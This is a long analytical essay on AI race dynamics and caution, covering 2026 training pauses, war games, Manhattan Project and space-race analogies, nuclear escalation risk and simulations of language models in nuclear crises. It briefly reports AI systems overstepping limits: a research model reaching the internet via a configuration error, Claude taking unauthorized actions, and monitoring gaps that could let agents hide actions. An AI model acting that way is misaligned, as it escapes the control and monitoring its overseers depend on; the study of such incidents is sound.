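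OpenAI's second reason for concern was that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model over such concerns.

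OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and announced on 1 September that it would release Astra soon, with tighter limits on its hacking abilities. It paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days.

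In April, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public, and from early that month it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Gizmodo. After the summer's incidents, it also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). It did so to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though ETV Bharat reported that he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

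OpenAI acknowledged that these decisions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, or one extra chip for every five. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that extra chip for research, which is the trade-off between safety and speed described in the models.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, but weaker evidence that developers would stop before anything went wrong. OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's training pause came after the companies' systems had broken into other people's computers. A company in that position risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so commercial self-interest alone could make it stop. OpenAI's delay of Astra is somewhat better evidence of foresight, because Astra had no part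 in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Earlier haste may also have contributed to the incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Competition may have discouraged it from paying for more monitoring, or it may have misjudged the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

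Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a developer can evidently pause without having committed to it. But Anthropic dropped the promise because it feared stopping while a careless competitor continued, and in August its main competitor was slowing down too.

### Did rivals take advantage?

Siegler wrote on 19 August that the frontier looked "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the developers had no formal agreement. Because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of each other, neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. Some competitors kept going. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in an article headlined *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, though Meta soon had a delay of its own. There is no clear public evidence that any American or Chinese developer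 overtook either company because of the pauses.

This was a weak test, however. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic did the same with its pauses, so competitors could hardly plan around them. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average. Even that overstates the time lost, because other research continued. A six-month halt announced in advance would give rivals far more time and a much stronger reason to use it.

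Commercial competition continued throughout. In the first days of October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began to introduce a new version of ChatGPT, and Google announced an AI agent for offices. These launches show that a developer can hold back its most powerful systems and still compete for customers with the rest. They are not evidence that the companies had abandoned caution, since a cheaper model need not be more dangerous.

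David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind the best American ones. He fears that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever is ahead when it begins dominate the market. A company that is behind has little commercial reason to join a slowdown and good reason to catch up while others slow down.

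Developers that might lose customers by slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but they may then be sued under competition law. In September, four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development.

### What players do in an AI war game

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of its authors ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the consequences.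 If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually helps determine whether the result is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, from university courses, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and similar organisations. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many players therefore knew the arguments for caution well.

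The teams playing companies usually raced anyway. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves or left it until the end. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice to delay, and no team ever delayed because of an imminent danger. Some players did pause development earlier, which often prevented a catastrophe. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one party usually broke it.

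The game also offers weak evidence that rivalry between companies does more damage than rivalry between governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the game. Players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But governments often joined the companies' race by funding or partnering with them, so the two rivalries soon became linked.

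Role-play proves very little about what real leaders would do. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so China's behaviour in these games largely reflects their idea of the country. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast and had companies run ahead unless governments acted early, so they partly built in the finding that governments react too late. The results rest mainly on the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

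The game's ending may distort its most striking result, because a team that waits on the last turn never gets another chance to win, whereas a real company can release its model the next month. OpenAI did delay Astra for safety reasons, though Astra is worth much less than the technology at the end of the game. The game is best treated as a demonstration that people who understand the danger can still persuade themselves to race.

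### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible German bomb, and many of the project's scientists were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb programme, but the Allies did not know this.

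In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The American project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos that winter because he no longer saw a reason for the work, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to resign on those grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August.

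By then the project had other purposes. American leaders wanted to end the war with Japan, which had no serious prospect of building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had regarded Russia as the enemy. The government had also spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion cost, and officials expected to have to justify the spending. Many scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

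A project that needed fear of a rival to start can continue without it. Competition among American companies could likewise keep AI development going without a foreign rival. The parallel with the Manhattan Project has limits, because the United States was still fighting a world war in 1945 and one government controlled the whole project. That government could have stopped the work with a single order, but stopping several private companies would be much harder.

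The wartime race to build the bomb cannot fully explain the two best-known fatal accidents at Los Alamos, because both happened after Japan had announced its surrender. Harry Daghlian in August 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946 received lethal doses of radiation while doing experiments by hand on the same plutonium core. Habits formed during the race may have persisted after the reason for hurrying had gone.

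### Two fatal accidents in the space race

On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo mission. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew could not open it against the rising pressure. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket was unfuelled. Less than three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed.

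Rivalry between states explains the Soviet accident well. The uncrewed Soyuz tests had all gone badly. But the Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted an impressive success. The leaders had no customers or investors to satisfy, although rival design bureaus competed for their support.

The American case is more mixed. Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the 1960s for reaching the Moon so that the United States would beat the Soviet Union, which put pressure on NASA and its contractors. But engineers had also come to believe that pure oxygen was safe enough after sixteen crewed flights with it. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather against engineers' warnings, and seven people died. NASA was no longer racing the Soviet Union by then, so a demanding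 schedule can be dangerous even without a foreign rival.

Secrecy during the space race made it harder for one side to learn from the other. Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died in 1961 after a fire in a chamber with an oxygen-rich atmosphere, and the Soviet Union concealed his death until the 1980s. The news might have made NASA more careful, though the agency already knew of oxygen fires in American laboratories.

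After the accidents, both countries stopped sending people into space for at least about a year and a half while they corrected the faults. They resumed within weeks of each other in October 1968, and neither had used the other's delay to reach the Moon. As in the summer of 2026, competitors slowed down after visible failures, and these happened close enough together to limit what either side lost.

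In December 1968 NASA successfully sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, whose previous test had suffered serious engine problems. NASA had changed its plan for the flight mainly because the lunar lander was delayed, but reports that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon added urgency.

Both space programmes could correct their mistakes because each accident killed only a few people and left everyone else able to investigate. Developers had the same opportunity after the 2026 break-ins. They might not have it if an AI system permanently escaped human control, so becoming careful only after an accident offers little protection against the disasters that would matter most for civilisation's long-run trajectory.

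### Separating commerce from geopolitics

Most of the direct evidence that AI developers have become less cautious involves commercial competition. Anthropic changed its policy because of other developers, OpenAI's clause is about other developers' releases, and Google reacted to a San Francisco company's product. Geopolitics has a clearer influence on government, where officials cite competition with China to argue against rules that could stop companies from undercutting one another on safety. It is uncertain how many of those rules Washington would have adopted if China had been far behind.

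Researchers could track the precautions developers take before each release, such as how long outside testers have a model and how much computing power goes into monitoring it. They could then check whether these shrink after a strong release by an American competitor, and whether they shrink as much after a Chinese one. Chinese models also compete for customers, so this comparison alone would not isolate the effect of geopolitics. Researchers could also study events that change relations between the two governments without giving anyone a better product, such as a summit or new export controls. If testing times changed after American product launches but not after these events, commercial competition would be the better explanation.

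Researchers could also compare American developers with Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, which want many of the same customers as OpenAI but whose governments are not trying to dominate AI. If Cohere and Mistral cut testing as much as their American rivals under similar commercial pressure, rivalry between Washington and Beijing would explain little of what American developers do. To study the effect on governments, researchers could compare how Washington regulates AI with how it regulates new technologies in which China is no threat. Developers do not yet publish consistent enough figures on their testing for researchers to compare companies properly.

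## Whether an AI race makes war between nuclear powers more likely

Countries with nuclear weapons have rarely fought one another. The Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and May 2025, but none of these conflicts became a full-scale war. An AI race could make such a war more likely by changing how armed forces behave in a crisis, or by leading a government to believe that it must fight now because it will be too weak later.

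### Have arms races led to war before?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He decided whether two states were in an arms race by multiplying the growth rates of their military spending. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

Critics soon objected to how Wallace had counted wars and arms races. Erich Weede pointed out in 1980 that Wallace had split large wars into many small ones. A war between two alliances of three great powers involves nine pairs of enemies, so it can look like nine confirmations. Because Wallace multiplied the two countries' growth rates, one country's sudden rearmament could also count as a race even if the other hardly responded. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted a build-up only if both states had raised their military spending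 by about 8% a year over three years. He found that 3 of the 12 disputes that followed such a build-up became wars (25%), compared with 10 of about 70 others (about 14%). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Susan Sample re-tested both methods from 1997 onwards. She found that mutual build-ups made great-power disputes more likely to become wars before the Second World War, but not clearly afterwards. Wallace and Diehl had also studied only disputes, so they would have missed any arms race that stopped a dispute from starting. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead studied pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, and reported in 2005 that both disputes and wars were more common during arms races. In 2011, Rider, Diehl and Michael Findley found that arms races were linked to war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

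States also arm because they expect to fight, so even a strong association would not prove that arms races cause wars. These studies measure military budgets, whereas most AI spending comes from private companies building data centres. The studies give some reason to worry about old rivals arming against each other, but they are a poor guide to AI.

### Less time to decide

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket engines.

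Petrov doubted a warning system he knew to be new and unreliable, but an officer might find it harder to doubt an AI that had been right a thousand times. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement by the European Leadership Network and its partner organisations, warns that putting AI into attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could raise the risk of nuclear use. AI could also speed up the conventional fighting that comes before a nuclear crisis. If one side's systems can choose targets and recommend counterattacks within minutes, the other side has to automate to keep up. Its forces might then destroy a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear command before any political leader has discussed the strike.

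However, AI could give leaders more time to think if it sorted the sensor data sooner, since it does not shorten a missile's half-hour flight. It might also catch some false alarms, though engineers have no data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. A government whose submarines can retaliate after any attack does not have to decide within half an hour. The pressure to act quickly therefore depends heavily on whether leaders trust their forces to survive an attack.

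### The dead hand and the human in the loop

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in it, describes how it was meant to work:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
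2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
3. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. The officers can launch special rockets that broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country.

Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

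The system may have made war less likely in one respect. A leader who trusted it did not need to launch on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if he waited and was killed. But the officers in the bunker would have had to decide with almost no information except from the machines.

Governments now promise to keep a human "in the loop". The US Defense Department has used this phrase since 2012 for a weapon that needs a person to select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it doesn't need permission to attack. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states:

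| State | Statement | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026, repeating a 2022 policy | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom and France | August 2022, with the United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
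| Russia | 2026 report to a treaty conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel and North Korea | None listed | |

China's position on human control has changed. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not join the roughly 60 countries that adopted a non-binding text on the subject at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed the principle.

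The American, British and French pledge covers the information that leaders receive, but the Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision. A false AI warning to both presidents that missiles were coming would not violate the Biden–Xi statement. The pledges do rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, which is valuable. But the Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

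### How quickly the three armed forces are adopting AI

American haste is the best documented, because officials put it in writing. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, and named China's larger forces as the reason. The program reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Pete Hegseth called for the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test a model for military work, though much of that work is writing reports and searching documents.

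Hegseth also wanted developers' contracts to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it considered current models too unreliable to control. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said it had kept similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and the first court rulings were split.

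The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon was rushing to build weapons without human control, particularly if OpenAI did obtain similar limits. The dispute may matter more for its effect on other developers, who now know that refusing the government can be expensive.

American newspapers reported that the US military used Claude to help select targets in the war with Iran that began that February. Some critics suspect that the speed of AI-assisted targeting contributed to mistaken strikes, but this is unproven, and such mistakes can have other causes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners, working without modern AI, had relied on outdated information. That attack by one nuclear power on another's embassy led to protests and an apology, but no fighting.

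China publishes much less about its armed forces, but its military does publish procurement requests. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China's AI Arsenal*, describe a rapid effort to make AI part of China's military modernisation. Their research group also studied thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The requests are good evidence of what officers want to buy, but not of what works or how carefully anyone tested it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had little chance to learn what works in combat. Claims that Beijing is cutting corners on the safety of military AI are therefore mostly inference.

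Russia has been using autonomous drones in combat. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have built drones that can continue without a pilot. Some Russian models lock on to a target that the operator has chosen and steer themselves for the last stretch. Ukrainian military intelligence says that a newer one, the V2U, carries an Nvidia computer and can search for and choose targets by itself. The wreckage is solid evidence of the hardware, but it is harder to establish how often such drones choose their own targets. Both sides developed these drones in haste because of the war, and would probably have done so without any competition over AGI.

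### Misjudging the balance of power

Governments are more likely to fight when each thinks it would win. AI makes it easier for them to overestimate their chances, because a rival's progress is hard to measure from outside. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, writes in her own chapter of a collection by her and colleagues that companies' timetables can differ from their governments'. A foreign government could therefore mistake a commercial decision for a military one.

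Suppose American planners see Chinese models trailing by seven months and assume that China is behind in every military use of AI, but Chinese officers have a specialised system that they believe could disable American satellites. In a confrontation over a disputed island, each side would expect the other to back down. Deliberate deception would add to the confusion. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that American forces use AI to deceive opponents.

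But uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. In a summary that an Argentine defence university reposted, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that not knowing what AGI will do could either strengthen the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a vague danger. Nuclear weapons also make misjudgements about AI less important, because even a government that badly misjudges who would win an air battle can hardly doubt that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

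### Fear of losing the deterrent

That reassurance disappears if a government believes that its nuclear weapons will soon be useless. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told senators that AGI might produce "a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Officials in Moscow and Beijing can read such testimony too. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. So governments might not feel safe even if Fearon is right that they could protect their weapons with decoys and other countermeasures.

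In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and in 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs of one. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, the KGB also used a computer model to rate Soviet power relative to the United States, which was set at 100. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 or more safe and a score below 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score was 45. The United States was not planning an attack, but some Soviet forces raised their readiness in November 1983 during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how dangerous that was.

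Governments that fear for their deterrent have usually built more weapons instead of starting a war. After the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, Russia developed new weapons to get around them, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents. Some responses are safer than others. Extra submarines let a government wait before retaliating, but keeping missiles ready to launch on warning, or allowing junior commanders to fire them, makes an accident more likely.

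### Striking before the rival succeeds

A government might also attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Fearon argued in a 1995 article on the causes of war that two states may both prefer peace today, but if one is about to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use that strength against the other later.

Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and one of them is sure that its rival's AI will soon let the rival take everything. If that state goes to war now, it has a 50% chance of winning it all, but it suffers damage worth 20 either way. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to it and waiting is worth nothing, so it attacks. If the war would be nuclear and the damage 200, fighting is worth 50 − 200 = −150, so the state waits, even though it will lose its whole share.

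Nuclear weapons therefore remove most of the temptation to fight, unless defeat would be far worse than losing what the states share. A declining state that values permanent subjugation at −500 would fight if it were certain of that outcome, but it can't be certain. If *p* is the chance that the rival's project succeeds, waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 500*p*, which is worse than fighting (−150) only when *p* is above about 36%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a government would need both an extreme fear of defeat and considerable confidence that the rival's AI would work.

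In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways such pressure could lead to war. They think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. One plausible reason is that a state without AGI would have to risk nuclear war over a project that might fail, while a state that already had AGI would have a real but temporary advantage to protect. Katzke and Futerman mainly feared an attack by the country that was behind, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, a country that wins the race might be the more likely attacker.

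That conclusion is a judgement about scenarios, but it fits the historical record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but neither country attacked.

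Data centres have already become targets in conventional war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect large data-centre campuses to become high-value targets. But Iran was already at war, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

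*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project. The options it raises include, in some circumstances, military strikes on Chinese data centres. Governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid, and the exercise might well convince officials that an attack would be a terrible idea. But a Chinese general who read the report would have a new reason to hide the country's data centres and prepare to retaliate. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI, which might be harder to build while Washington was studying how it might attack.

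A safer approach is to make an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' military AI, whatever happens in the race. A government that could survive coming second for a while would have less reason to start a war. Other strategists would deliberately use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

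### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. For years some Taiwanese and American commentators called this a "silicon shield", because China needed the chips too and would not want to destroy the factories. Export controls have weakened that argument by limiting what China can buy from Taiwan, so it would lose less if production stopped.

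The United States would lose much more than China if war or a blockade closed Taiwan's chip factories. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and most of this American advantage in new chips would disappear. Chinese leaders who believed that American companies were a year away from an AI that would give the United States a decisive advantage might see a blockade as a way to stop them without bombing American soil. American dependence on the factories also gives Washington a stronger reason to defend Taiwan.

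This scenario faces several objections. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so a blockade might come too late to stop a project that was close to success. China could not simply take over Taiwan's chip factories, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of engineers who might leave. A war would also cut China off from much of its foreign trade. As new factories in Arizona expand, Taiwan will matter less to American AI. And Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so AI is more likely to affect the timing and stakes of a crisis there than to be its main cause.

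### What language models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in nuclear crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with nuclear signalling at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more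 aggressive one and told only that side.

Payne reports that 95% of the games reached the tactical nuclear level and 76% reached strategic threats. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen very aggressive actions.

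The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because any action above 450 appears to count as tactical nuclear use, including a strategic threat at 850 that involves no explosion. In one game, Claude chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games, mostly by showing restraint, but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The deadline games resemble a race in which a government thinks its time is running out. However, twelve games are very few, and Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones.

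A much larger experiment found more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of theirs.

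The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose the threat or use of nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but 10% when advising the United States. This difference need not be bias, since the two countries have very different military positions.

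The two studies differ mainly in their design. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could win or lose, and some of their instructions encouraged boldness, such as a warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions with nothing to win. Payne's games are more realistic in having an opponent and several rounds, as a real crisis does, but real leaders also have families, cities and allies to lose. Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, and newer models have since replaced all of Payne's. No government proposes to let such models decide on nuclear war, so the results are more relevant to staff officers who might ask a model for options and receive a different answer from the one their colleagues got.

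### Could AI make rivals safer?

Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely, if development is open enough for governments to follow one another's progress. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when no country knows what AI the others have. She compares it to 1945–1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

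She also expects AGI itself to help. Before a government imposed a blockade, for example, an AI could estimate the economic damage, the political reaction in the other country and the chance of escalation. If rivals used similar models, they might reach similar forecasts and be less likely to misread one another. Under her plan, governments and companies could run their own simulations with shared methods, so they would not need a single world AI. They could reveal their progress through measures such as tracking chips and electricity use.

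Speed helps only if it does not make each year more dangerous. Suppose a slow transition lasts ten years with a 2% risk of war each year, and a fast one lasts two years with a 10% annual risk. The total risk is about 18% for the slow transition and 19% for the fast one. Miles Brundage, who argues against Kreps in the same volume, thinks that speed itself creates crises because competitors cut corners and governments cannot adapt in time. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, makes a similar comparison with the early nuclear arms race but draws the opposite conclusion from Kreps and calls for a rapid move to détente and AI arms control.

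Openness is the harder part of her proposal. Kreps acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time to build shared methods. If Amodei is right that it is only a year or two away, progress would be fast but without the openness she proposes.

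The experiments with language models also give little reason to hope that AI will prevent misunderstandings. Payne's models predicted their opponents fairly well but failed at the most important moments. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, predicted restraint anyway, and lost to a nuclear attack on that same turn. Better models may predict more accurately, and comparing several forecasts could expose some mistakes. But governments would also have to trust a reassuring forecast. The KGB's computer model made Soviet leaders more afraid because it was built on their own assumptions about American power.

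## Whether the outcome would last for centuries

An AI race would affect the long-run trajectory of civilisation only if its outcome survived every rebellion, invasion, invention and change of mind that might undo it. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, for example, but invasion ended it after twelve.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If a regime has a 1% chance of ending in any given year, its chance of lasting two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

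| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, so many people would live and die under it. It would still be almost certain to end within a thousand years.

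Nobody knows the yearly risk that a regime using advanced AI would fall, and this uncertainty makes it more likely to last a very long time than a single best guess of the risk suggests. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.004% in the first case and 90% in the second, which averages to 45%. Using the average risk of about 0.5% would instead give a chance of only 0.6%. Someone who thinks permanent rule is probably impossible should therefore still take it seriously.

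### What has lasted so far

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that they typically last about 19 years. That means a constitution has roughly a 4% or 5% chance of ending in any given year. The American constitution is a rare exception, but Americans have amended it a great deal, including to abolish slavery.

Forms of government can outlast particular governments. No Chinese dynasty of the past 1,500 years lasted much longer than three centuries, but emperors ruled China for most of the period from 221 BC to 1912. Religions have lasted even longer, though their followers' beliefs have often changed.

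Economists have also looked for effects that last long after their causes have ended. Spain forced villagers in parts of Peru to work in its mines until 1812. Melissa Dell reported in 2010 that households in those areas still consumed about 25% less than similar households nearby. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2012 that German towns that had massacred Jews during the Black Death were more likely to attack Jews in the 1920s, almost 600 years later.

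Morgan Kelly challenged this kind of research in 2019. Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a map of some medieval event can match a map of modern behaviour by chance. Kelly re-examined 27 studies and found that, in most of them, randomly generated maps with similar clusters often explained the modern data better than the supposed historical cause.

Even if the original findings are right, they concern differences in income or prejudice between nearby towns, which are much weaker effects than lasting control over a civilisation. Voigtländer and Voth also found that hostility toward Jews persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. History therefore gives little reason to expect any regime to last 1,000 years, at least while it has contact with outsiders and depends on people who age and die.

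### How AI could keep a regime in power

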